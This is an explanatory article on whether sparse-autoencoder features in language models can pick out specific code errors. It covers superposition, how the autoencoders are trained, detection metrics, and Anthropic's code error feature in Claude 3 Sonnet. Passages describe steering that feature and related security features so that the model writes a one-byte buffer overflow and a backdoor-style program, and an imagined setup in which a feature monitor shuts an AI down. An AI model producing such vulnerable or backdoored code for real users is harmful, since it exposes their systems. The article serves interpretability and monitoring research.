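# Can sparse-autoencoder features in language models represent specific code errors?

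## What would it mean for a model to have a feature for one code error?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It splits that activity into a very large number of parts called features, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that responds to a wide range of errors in computer code. A feature that general is too coarse for many purposes, because errors such as a misspelt variable and a division by zero have different causes and need different fixes. A monitoring tool would be more useful if it distinguished them. Whether features can be that specific depends on how models store information, how the autoencoder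 learns, and what we count as a feature "for" an error.

### A misspelt variable inside a language model

Templeton and colleagues used a two-line Python function as a test case:

```python
def add(left, right):
    return left + rihgt
```

The second line misspells `right`. Python still accepts the definition because it looks up names only when the function runs. A call such as `add(1, 2)` then stops with a `NameError` and prints a traceback, which shows where the program failed and why.

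A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An odd string like `rihgt` usually breaks into several. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers at every layer, called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, these activations build up as a running total called the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes. The total holds hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It starts as a list of numbers for the token alone, and each layer takes the total so far as input and adds its output. Some of what a layer adds comes from earlier tokens, so a total that started as a fragment of `rihgt` can come to encode that the function has no parameter of that name. Information flows only forward through the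 text, so the activation at `left`, just before the misspelling, cannot reflect it.

Looking for the error in a single neuron, a unit inside a layer whose output is one number, mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and call a unit monosemantic if it responds to only one concept. Single coordinates of the residual stream are no better because, as Elhage and colleagues note, one could rotate the whole space and adjust the layers to match without changing what the model does.

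Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a fixed list of numbers, one for each number in an activation. To measure a direction's strength in an activation, researchers take the dot product, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For the activation (2, 0, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), the strength is 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2.

A space of *D* dimensions has room for only *D* directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, language models store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, a false signal on one concept's direction when other concepts are active. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, point out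 that superposition helps only if the concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at once. Code errors such as undefined variables should be sparse, since most tokens in most texts have nothing to do with them.

Bricken and colleagues tried to train models whose neurons each respond to a single concept, but gave up the approach. One of their calculations shows part of the reason. It considers one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens in the other three contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training favours the second, polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower, even though the example involves no superposition.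 So researchers leave the model as it is and try to separate its concepts afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The autoencoder takes one activation *x* at a time and has *F* units, with *F* usually much larger than the number of dimensions. In the version that Templeton and colleagues trained, the encoder gives each unit *i* a strength

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

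where the weights $w_i$ and the offset $b_i$ come from training, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The unit fires on a token when $f_i(x)$ is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions $d_i$ plus a constant $c$:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a large sample of activations:

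$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each unit's activity and so pushes most units to zero on any given token. The penalty multiplies each $f_i$ by $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the length of its direction, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to compensate, without setting any more units to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a high λ loses information from the activation, while a low λ reconstructs it better but uses a larger and less interpretable set of active units.

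A feature is one unit of the autoencoder together with its direction, and the full set of features is called a dictionary. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, and on average, fewer than 300 were active on any given token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may lie outside the features. That remainder could include some of what the model computes about a code error.

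The loss doesn't refer to code, errors or labels. If a unit ends up firing on undefined variables, that is because a separate direction for them lowered the loss. People name the unit later, usually after looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly. A feature has two lists of numbers, $w_i$ for detection and $d_i$ for rebuilding. Cunningham and colleagues forced the two to be the same, whereas Templeton and colleagues let them differ. Checking when a feature fires tests $w_i$, while pushing the model along the feature's direction tests $d_i$.

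Autoencoders differ mainly in the rule that determines which units fire. The ReLU version above keeps every positive value and relies on the penalty for sparsity, but the penalty also shrinks the values of units that should fire. TopK keeps the *k* largest units on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied TopK to OpenAI's GPT-4. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU, which gives each unit its own threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. JumpReLU penalises the number of active units instead of their total strength.

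### Four meanings of "a code error feature"

The phrase covers at least four different things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

| Short name | What the feature responds to | In the `add` example |
|---|---|---|
| Error report | Text that reports an error | The traceback that ends in `NameError` |
| Faulty code | Code that contains a fault of any type | `rihgt` in the second line, before anyone runs it |
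| Error type | Code that contains a fault of one type | `rihgt`, but not `1 / 0` |
| Failure forecast | A sign, inside the model, that code it has yet to write will fail | A request for an `add` function, before the first line exists |

A feature for error reports only has to detect the words "Traceback" and "Error", which also occur in forum posts that contain no code. A feature for faulty code has to detect that the misspelled name `rihgt` doesn't match the parameter list one line above. The two features are easy to confuse because the fault and the traceback tend to appear a few lines apart in a recorded programming session. Testing on faulty code that nobody has run yet, or on a traceback pasted without its program, can distinguish them.

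Error types can also be defined more broadly or more narrowly. `NameError` describes how a Python program stops, and it covers several mistakes, such as a misspelling, a forgotten import, or a variable that the programmer never set. In C, the same misspelling prevents the program from compiling, so no exception occurs. A buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, may produce no error message. A feature might therefore be specific to the exception, to undefined names across languages, or only to misspelt parameters.

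Predicting failure differs from the other cases because there is no faulty code yet for the model to process. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) looked for directions tied to the correctness of a model's own programs. They report that these directions reliably predict incorrect code, but that using them to correct code involved a trade-off between fixing errors and preserving programs that were already right. Such a prediction could rest on the difficulty of the task alone, without any information about which error will occur.

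### What a clean representation would have to pass

Suppose a researcher has a feature that seems to represent undefined names. Its precision is the share of its firings in which an undefined name is present. Anthropic's papers call this specificity, but in statistics that word means the share of negative cases that a test correctly leaves unflagged. Bricken and colleagues measured precision for a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. Precision was 25% among the weakest firings and 98% among strong ones, so a claim about precision is incomplete without the activation threshold.

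A program can detect Arabic script by its fixed set of characters. For more abstract concepts, Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade about a thousand activations of each feature on a scale from 0 to 3. Code errors fall between these cases in how easily they can be checked. Deciding whether a text is "about deception" takes judgement, but running a function shows whether it raises a `NameError`, at least for inputs that reach the faulty line.

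Precision also depends on how common the error is in the test material. If a feature fires on 80% of functions with an undefined name and 1% of functions without one, its precision is 99% in a test set where half the functions have the error. In a codebase where one function in a thousand has it, precision falls to about 7%, because false alarms then far outnumber correct detections.

Recall, which Anthropic calls sensitivity, is the share of undefined names on which the feature fires. A feature with high precision can still have low recall. Cunningham and colleagues describe one that fires only on apostrophes but misses many of them; other features cover the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't". People can also give a feature a label that is broader than what it detects. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation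 "stop" received a high score under an earlier automated method. Similarly, people could easily label a feature for misspelt parameters "NameError".

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how reliably features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, fire on texts similar to those that activate them. For each feature, they collected texts on which it fires, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts made the feature fire. Of 1,347 features that scored high for interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poorly generated texts do not seem to explain these failures, since human raters judged 79% of a sample of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% for real examples themselves.

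That is only about 6% of features, but the sample leaned towards easy cases. Tian and colleagues kept only features that still fired when they cut the text to ten tokens on either side, and they acknowledge that this may favour simpler features. Whether a name is undefined often depends on a parameter list much further away. The researchers also measured whether a feature fires on texts like its own examples, which is a weaker requirement than firing on every undefined name.

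A feature can do well on both counts and still be a general error detector if the test set holds only undefined names and correct code. To test whether the feature distinguishes undefined names from similar errors, the set also needs to include divisions by zero, wrong argument types, typos in English prose, and the same function with the spelling corrected. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a related test, Targeted Probe Perturbation, from SAEBench, a collection of standard tests for sparse autoencoders. Researchers first train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on labeled activations for each of several related classes. Removing the features tied to one class should make that class's probe less accurate without affecting the others. The benchmark removes between 2 and 500 features at a time, so even a perfect score would show only that a group of features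 separates the classes, not that each class has its own single feature.

The remaining test is whether the feature affects the model's output. Bricken and colleagues point out that an autoencoder learns only from activations, so a feature could reflect a pattern in the training text that has no effect on what the model writes. Researchers check this by steering, which means changing the feature's strength while the model runs. Turning up a clean feature for undefined names on a correct `add` function should make the model predict a `NameError` and no other exception, and turning it down on the misspelt version should make the model predict the answer 3. Unrelated outputs should stay the same. SAEBench also includes a test of this kind, called RAVEL. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) gives the example of an edit that should change the model's answer about where a city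 is without changing its answer about the language people speak there. A broad error feature could produce a convincing error message and still fail such a test, because it would raise the odds of every exception.

### Reading the scores: F1 and AUROC

Most experiments on bug detection condense these matters into one or two numbers. A feature gives a value for each token, while the label "buggy" usually belongs to a whole function, so the experimenter first has to combine the values, for instance by taking the largest. A threshold then turns the result into a yes or no. Here are invented counts for 100 functions, 40 of them buggy:

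| | Buggy | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as buggy | 30 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false positives, FP) |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 40 (true negatives, TN) |

Precision is TP/(TP + FP) = 30/50 = 0.60, and recall is TP/(TP + FN) = 30/40 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower value:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{60}{90} \approx 0.67$$

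The F1 formula does not use true negatives, so F1 changes if the experimenter swaps the classes. With "correct" as the target, F1 for the same table is 80/110 ≈ 0.73.

Now take a classifier that labels every function buggy. It misses no bug, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals the share *p* of functions that are buggy. Hence

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot p \cdot 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

For the table above, where *p* = 0.4, flagging every function gives an F1 of 0.57, not far below the 0.67 of a detector that does carry information. On a balanced test set it gives 0.67, and if 90% of the functions are buggy it gives 0.95. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that a classifier with no information gets its best expected F1 by calling everything positive. Flagging a random share *q* of the functions gives about 2*pq*/(*p* + *q*), which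 grows with *q*. Tuning a useless feature's threshold for F1 will therefore make it flag everything, and the score will look good if most of the test functions are buggy.

A classifier that labels every function buggy has an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.5, the same as random guessing, whatever the value of *p*. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate, FP/(FP + TN), as the threshold is lowered. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen buggy function scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. This classifier gives every function the same score, so every comparison is a tie.

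For a detector with only two outputs, the area is (1 + recall − false-alarm rate)/2, or about 0.71 for the table above. The formula suits sparse features because they are zero most of the time. Consider a feature that fires on half of the buggy functions in a balanced test set and never on a correct one. Its F1 is 0.67, the same as for calling everything buggy, but its AUROC is 0.75 and its precision is perfect. However, AUROC doesn't account for how rare bugs are, so the feature with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate scores about 0.90 both in the balanced test set and in the codebase where 93% of its alarms are false.

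## What does the code error feature found in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to?

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The code error feature comes from the smallest, which has 1,048,576 features. Its label, 1M/1013764, gives the dictionary and the feature's number. Anthropic published the study in May 2024 and posted it to arXiv in May 2026. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 July 2025, and requests to it now fail. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its retired models, so it could repeat the experiments, but outsiders cannot.

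### From a misspelt name to a division by zero

The researchers looked at code because claims about it can be exact, such as whether a program is correct or what type a variable has. Their first prompt was the transcript of an interactive Python session, with the start-up banner, the `add` function containing `rihgt`, and the call `add(1, 2)`. The feature fires almost continuously from the misspelt name onward. No error message has appeared when the firing starts, and since information flows only forward through the text, the firing on `rihgt` cannot depend on the later call either. The feature must therefore respond to something about the code itself, not just to the word "Error" in a traceback.

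Templeton and colleagues then tested narrower explanations. To check whether the feature responded only to Python, they tried the same bug in C and in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp that writes the sum as `(+ left rihgt)`. To check whether it responded to typos in general, they put "turn rihgt" into walking directions in English. To check whether it responded only to typos in code, they tried faults that involve no misspelling. The table also shows what each piece of code does when run.

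| Text | Does the feature fire? | What happens on running it |
|---|---|---|
| `left + rihgt` in Python | Yes | A `NameError` when something calls the function |
| The same sum in C | Yes | The program does not compile |
| The same sum in Scheme | Yes | An unbound-variable error when something calls the function |
| "turn rihgt" in English | No | There is nothing to run |
| `1 / 0` in Python | Yes | A `ZeroDivisionError` |
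| `repeat("hello", -1)` in Python | Yes | No error; the call prints nothing |

The English test keeps the misspelling but changes everything around it, so the feature could still be responding to typos in code, whether or not they cause errors. A stricter control would put `rihgt` in a comment inside a working program, but Templeton and colleagues don't report one. The division by zero is better evidence that the feature isn't about spelling, because `1 / 0` contains no typo.

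The last row is odd because the researchers describe −1 as invalid input, but Python accepts it. The function `repeat` prints a message `n` times, and a loop over `range(-1)` has no steps, so the call finishes without printing anything or raising an exception. Perhaps the feature responds to code that a reader would consider a mistake, whether or not it fails, or perhaps the model wrongly predicts that this call will fail. One example isn't enough to tell which, but the difference would matter to anyone who wanted to use the feature to predict exceptions.

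The researchers also looked through texts in their dataset on which the feature fires. These included array overflows, writes to a null pointer (an address that points to no usable memory), additions of a string to an integer, calls that pass a string where the function needs an integer, and assertions of false claims such as `1==2`. They also included programs exiting with a nonzero error code, which doesn't necessarily involve a bug, since programs often return such a code on purpose to report a failure. So the feature responds to many types of faulty code and to some reports of failure. Templeton and colleagues conclude that it represents "a broad variety of errors in code".

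Although the code error feature is broad, a feature can represent something precise about a program. Another feature in the same dictionary, 1M/697189, responds to functions that perform addition. It fires on the function name `bar` if the code defines `bar` as a sum or has it call another function that adds, but not if the code defines it as a product. When the researchers turned this feature up on a function that multiplies, the model gave the result for 1 and 2 as 3 instead of 2, and wrote that the function returns the sum of its arguments. A feature for one type of error would need to be about as specific as this one.

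The error feature is also unusual in working across such different languages. Templeton and colleagues describe a group of features for syntax and other basic parts of code that carried over to some extent from Python to related languages like Java, but not to more distant ones like Haskell. The researchers suspect that more abstract features are more likely to span many languages, but the code error feature was the only concrete example they had found. They had picked the syntax features mainly for firing on Python examples, so the comparison is weak evidence of how common features that span many languages are.

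### Turning the feature up and down

Templeton and colleagues also steered the model with the code error feature. They split each activation *x* into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the part that the reconstruction misses. In the reconstruction they fixed the strength of feature *i* at a chosen value *v*, then added the missing part back. Everything except the one feature cancels, so the new activation is

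$$x' = x + \bigl(v - f_i(x)\bigr)\, d_i$$

They made this change at every token and give *v* as a multiple of the feature's highest strength on the autoencoder's training data. A negative *v* pushes the activation backwards along the feature's direction, into a state that no text could produce by itself, because ReLU keeps $f_i(x)$ at zero or above. On a token where the feature is at its maximum, setting *v* to −5 times the maximum moves the activation by six times the maximum.

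In the first experiment, the prompt held a correct `add` function and the call `add(1, 2)`. With the feature at 3 times its maximum, the model continued the session with a traceback that ended in this line:

```
TypeError: unsupported operand type(s) for +: 'int' and 'int'
```

Python prints messages of this form when `+` cannot combine two values, such as an integer and a string. Python can always add two integers, so the message is false. The rest of the traceback is also wrong, because it places the function in a file called `add.py` in somebody's documents folder, whereas the code in the prompt came from an interactive session, for which Python gives the file name as `<stdin>`. The traceback also included a real person's name, which the researchers removed. The model correctly gave `<stdin>` when it predicted the error for the misspelt function without steering.

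The feature most likely represents something like "an error occurs here", while other parts of the model determine the type of error. The researchers do not draw this inference, which is based on the error message. The prompt provides most of the message's details: the function, the failing line, the operator and the types of 1 and 2. It gives no reason for the failure, since there isn't one. The model seems to have produced a type of error that often goes with `+` and filled in the types from the prompt. If the feature stood for undefined names, turning it up should have produced a `NameError`.

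This is one output from one prompt, and other readings are possible. Two of the cases in the researchers' list, adding a string to an integer and passing a string for an integer, are type errors in Python, so the feature could be partly specific to `TypeError`. Turning the feature up on other correct programs would help to decide, but Templeton and colleagues report no such tests. If a division produced a `ZeroDivisionError` and a list lookup an `IndexError`, the error type would be coming from the program, whereas if `TypeError` kept appearing, the feature would be partly determining the type.

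The second experiment suppressed the feature. Given the misspelt function and the same call, the model normally predicts a traceback ending in a `NameError` for `rihgt`. With the feature set to −5 times its maximum, it instead predicted 3, the answer a correct program would give. Since the same feature had also produced a false `TypeError`, this result again fits a signal shared by different types of error. To arrive at 3, the steered model must still have treated `rihgt` as the second argument.

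In the third experiment, the researchers ended the prompt with an extra `>>>`, which Python displays when it is ready for a new line of code. With the feature set to −5 times its maximum, the model rewrote the function with `right` spelt correctly, then called it. Templeton and colleagues see a deep connection between the feature and the model's understanding of bugs, though they warn that the rewriting is sensitive to details of the prompt. But steering may only make errors unlikely in the rest of the session. A corrected definition would then be a natural next line, and the model would need no separate ability to repair code.

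The steering strengths are another reason for caution. The researchers usually had to push features beyond the range seen in training to get interesting results. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the output typically turned into nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. They suspect that large values are necessary because they change one feature at a time, while in normal use several related features would be active together. If that is right, a real `rihgt` may activate a group of features, some of which could be more specific than 1M/1013764. Setting *v* to zero would switch the feature off, but the negative experiments went below zero, so they don't show whether the model would still predict the `NameError` if the feature were merely inactive.

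Templeton and colleagues do not claim that the feature covers every form of error. They suspect that "there are many features representing different kinds of errors", but they do not describe any feature specific to a single exception type.

The researchers compared steering with the code error feature to a simpler method. For this feature and six others that had worked well, they built a steering direction from a few example texts, typically the ones that had led them to the feature. They computed the model's average activation at the last token of examples with the concept and subtracted the same average for examples without it. This direction steered the model about as well as the feature in two cases, but they could not get useful results from it in the other five, including code errors. With so few examples this is a weak baseline, and the researchers acknowledge that methods of this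 kind could do as well as features or better with more data.

### Separate features for vulnerabilities and backdoors

Templeton and colleagues found two other features that concern code faults, both related to security. One, 1M/570621, responds to security vulnerabilities. They found it by training a linear classifier on the features' activity over a small set of programs labeled secure or vulnerable, then looking for the features that separated the two groups. The other, 34M/1385669, comes from the largest dictionary and responds to discussion of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system.

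With the vulnerability feature at 5 times its maximum, the model wrote a C program containing a buffer overflow. The program copies the text "Hello, World!" into newly reserved memory. The text has 13 characters, but C marks the end of a string with one more byte, so the copy needs 14. The unsteered model reserved 14 bytes, but the steered model reserved only 13, so the copy runs one byte past the end. The steered program also never releases the memory. As with the false `TypeError`, the kind of fault may have come from the program being written rather than from the feature. Getting the length wrong by one is an obvious way to make string copying in C unsafe, and a feature for vulnerabilities in general would be enough to produce that error. Turning up the backdoor feature made the model write a program that opens a network port and sends user input to it, with variable names such as `socket_backdoor`.

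Neither feature is limited to code. The vulnerability feature fires on vulnerable programs, abstract discussion of vulnerabilities, and images of people bypassing security measures. The backdoor feature fires on images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. Templeton and colleagues see this generality as grounds for optimism, because an autoencoder trained on discussions of a danger might also detect actual instances of it. But it could produce false positives when someone scans a codebase, since a security bulletin that explains buffer overflows could activate the vulnerability feature just as a program that contains one does. The smallest dictionary does make some distinction, with a separate feature, 1M/598678, for the word "vulnerability" in a security context.

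These features overlap with the code error feature. The researchers' list for 1M/1013764 includes array overflow, and writing past the end of an array is also a common vulnerability. A program with that fault might activate both features, one because the code is wrong and the other because an attacker could exploit it. The dictionary seems to divide faults at least partly by why they matter to people, which differs from how a programmer would sort them by exception type.

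### Do the same features appear in a larger dictionary?

The larger dictionaries are an obvious place to look for narrower error features, if any exist. Templeton and colleagues follow three groups of neighbouring features, around the Golden Gate Bridge, immunology and inner conflict, across their dictionaries. The code error feature is in none of these groups, so it is unclear whether it remains in the larger dictionaries, splits into narrower features or disappears.

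Two weeks after the study appeared, Robert Huben published *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* in his newsletter, *From AI to ZI*. Huben had worked on autoencoders himself as a co-author of the 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues. He praised the study and named the code error feature as one he especially liked, but he doubted that features carry over reliably at all and questioned whether the method can find a particular feature that somebody wants.

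To check, Huben took the 22 features from the smallest dictionary in the study's appendix of additional safety-relevant features and looked for a related one for each among those from the largest. He found counterparts for 7. For example, the feature for "Villainous plots to take over the world" roughly matches one for expressions of a desire to seize power, but he found no match for the feature on the word "vulnerability" or for one on phishing attacks. He concluded that current autoencoders do not find a consistent set of features, and that whether one finds an important feature might depend on the random starting point of its training.

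The tally is not strong enough evidence for that conclusion. A commenter replied that nobody should treat the appendix as a complete list, and estimated an 80% chance that the largest dictionary has counterparts for at least some of the missing features. Checking would have required help from Anthropic. Huben agreed that the list might be incomplete, but wondered how the researchers would then have ended up listing such neatly matched pairs. He also matched features by their short descriptions, most of which a language model wrote, and a feature's description can change while its function stays the same. In any case, the code error feature is not among the 22.

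Another commenter thought the training data mattered more. He had trained an autoencoder only on chess data, and all of its features concerned chess. On this view, anyone who wants a feature for a particular concept should train on many texts that contain it. The study's own results on dictionary size and how common a concept is are broadly consistent with this, and they are relevant to whether a rare exception could get its own feature.

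### How often does it fire on something else?

Templeton and colleagues published no precision or recall for the code error feature, so their results don't show what share of its firings fall on correct code or what share of errors it misses. They graded the firings of four other features, which they chose for their straightforward interpretations: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For the code error feature, the hand-written prompts and the list of cases from the dataset show that it fires on many types of error.

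Recall was harder to measure in general, partly because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports a basic check on the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which was the most active feature on average for the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages.

The grades for the Golden Gate Bridge feature led to Huben's best-known complaint, that a feature shouldn't be equated with its strongest examples. Nearly all of this feature's strongest firings are on references to the bridge, but he estimated from the published graph that at least 90% of its firings, and perhaps as many as 99%, are weak. The median firing falls in the range that Claude 3 Opus, which did the grading, rated irrelevant to the bridge. He argued that the feature's name fits only if one ignores firings below a high threshold.

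Huben applied this to code by imagining an operator who finds a code error feature and shuts the AI down whenever it fires too much. He expected too many false alarms, because the feature would also fire on many things that are not errors. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss some real errors. Any detector has this trade-off, but his claim about this feature is a guess, because he had firing distributions only for the four graded features. The Golden Gate Bridge may also be a poor guide to code errors, since it is a single object and errors are a wide category.

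One commenter agreed that features shouldn't be judged by their strongest examples alone, but replied that the size of an activation still matters because removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. He proposed weighting each firing by its strength. In an invented case with 95 irrelevant firings of strength 1 and 5 relevant ones of strength 50, precision is 5% by count but 72% by strength (250 of 345). The weighted figure better reflects what the feature contributes to the model's activations, but an operator using a threshold of zero would still get 95 false alarms.

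The same commenter also worried that several weakly active features could each carry a little of the information about an error and together make the model write faulty code. He took Anthropic's negative steering as evidence against this, describing it as removing the feature. But the researchers steered at −5 times the maximum, which pushed the model hard in the opposite direction and could have overridden information held in other features as well. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that the information is spread across several features.

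Templeton and colleagues were not very concerned about low precision among the weakest activations. They did not expect weak activations to mean much, and had seen that setting them to zero can improve precision without adding much reconstruction error. The largest activations also have the most effect on the model's behaviour. The researchers still offer several explanations for why precision falls as activations weaken, and which of these is right would matter a good deal for code errors.

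The feature might fire more strongly when the model assigns a higher probability to an error being present. A weak firing on correct code would then indicate a small probability of an error, which a programmer might want to see. The feature might instead fire weakly on ideas related to errors, such as code that catches exceptions or a discussion of debugging, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does on other San Francisco landmarks. The label could also be slightly wrong, so that some firings that seem mistaken are correct for a concept nobody has named.

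One remaining explanation is that the autoencoder may be unable to separate neighbouring features cleanly, in which case a better one could help. The other is that a weak activation may be interference within the model from concepts unrelated to errors, and better labels would not remove that interference.

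## How does superposition blur one error with another?

How badly interference could blur one type of error with another depends on how the model arranges its overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks so small that one can draw the directions on paper.

### Five error types in two dimensions

The network's input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, each giving the strength of one concept. A concept has strength zero with probability *S*, and otherwise its strength is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to recover it:

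$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction for concept *i*. The network forms *h* by adding up the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by its strength. It reads a concept back by taking the dot product of *h* with the concept's direction and adding an offset $b_i$. A sparse autoencoder instead expands a few numbers into many. The toy network models the language model itself, and *h* corresponds to an activation.

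Training makes the squared error small, weighted by how important each concept is:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

If concepts are rare, most inputs contain one concept or none. For inputs with a single concept at full strength, the loss becomes

$$\sum_i I_i\bigl(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\bigr)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j+b_j)^2$$

The first sum falls when the network gives more concepts a direction, and the second rises when directions overlap. ReLU sets negative readings to zero, so two directions more than 90 degrees apart cause no error as long as only one of their concepts is present. Without ReLU, negative overlap also adds error, and the network never gains by storing more concepts than it has dimensions. The table applies the formula to five equally important concepts in two dimensions, with directions of length 1 and no offset.

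| Arrangement | Loss without ReLU | Loss with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts at right angles, three left out | 3 | 3 |
| Two pairs of opposite directions, one concept left out | 5 | 1 |
| All five in a regular pentagon | 7.5 | 0.95 |

The trained networks followed this pattern. When concepts were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

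Suppose the five concepts are Python exceptions, arranged around the pentagon in the order `NameError`, `TypeError`, `ZeroDivisionError`, `IndexError`, `KeyError`. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31. A `NameError` of strength 1 therefore gives a reading of 0.31 on both `TypeError` and `KeyError`, although neither is present. On the other two it gives −0.81, which ReLU removes. An offset of −0.31 removes the two false readings as well, but it doesn't always work when two errors are present:

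| Errors present | `NameError` | `TypeError` | `ZeroDivisionError` | `IndexError` | `KeyError` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `NameError` | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `NameError` and `TypeError` | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `NameError` and `ZeroDivisionError` | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the network's output shows a `TypeError`, which is absent, and neither of the two errors that are present. This happens because the `TypeError` direction lies halfway between the directions for those two errors, so their sum points exactly along it. Even when only one error is present, the offset lowers the true reading to 0.69 and hides any error with a strength below 0.31. Longer directions can make up for the lower reading, and the trained pentagons had them.

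Such collisions are rare if the concepts are rare. In one experiment that produced a regular pentagon, each concept was present 5% of the time, so two or more coincided on about 2.3% of inputs, a tenth of the inputs that contained any concept.

That figure assumes independent concepts, and error types may not be independent. An uncaught exception stops a Python program, so a traceback usually ends with a single error type, but one file can contain several faults, and a tutorial on exceptions mentions many. When Elhage and colleagues made concepts mutually exclusive, the network tended to give them opposite directions. When concepts always appeared together, the network placed their directions at right angles if it had room and close together if it did not.

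When the model had even less room, it merged a pair *a* and *b* into one direction, (*a* + *b*)/√2, and dropped the difference between them. If *a* and *b* were two types of error, the merged direction would signal that there was an error but not which one. In the experiment with three such pairs, all three merged when each pair was present on about a quarter of inputs or more. None merged when each was present on less than about 5%, and code errors are probably much rarer than that.

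A rare concept may also get no direction of its own. When one of the five concepts in the pentagon became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network rearranged the other four into two opposite pairs and gave the rare one no direction. A language model might also lack a separate direction for an obscure exception, in which case no autoencoder could find one. However, the exact thresholds are specific to these tiny networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones.

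### Noise at a realistic size

In a space with thousands of dimensions there is far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Take an activation with 4,096 numbers and give each concept a random direction of length 1. The dot product of two such directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. If 100 other concepts are active at strength 1, their contributions to the reading of any one concept partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is

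$$\sqrt{\frac{100}{4096}} = \frac{10}{64} \approx 0.16$$

A concept that is present gives a reading of about 1 along its direction, more than six standard deviations above the noise. In a single coordinate of the same activation, each concept contributes only about 0.016, while the other hundred together contribute noise of 0.16, ten times as much. A researcher who looks at one coordinate at a time could therefore miss a `NameError` that is obvious along the right direction.

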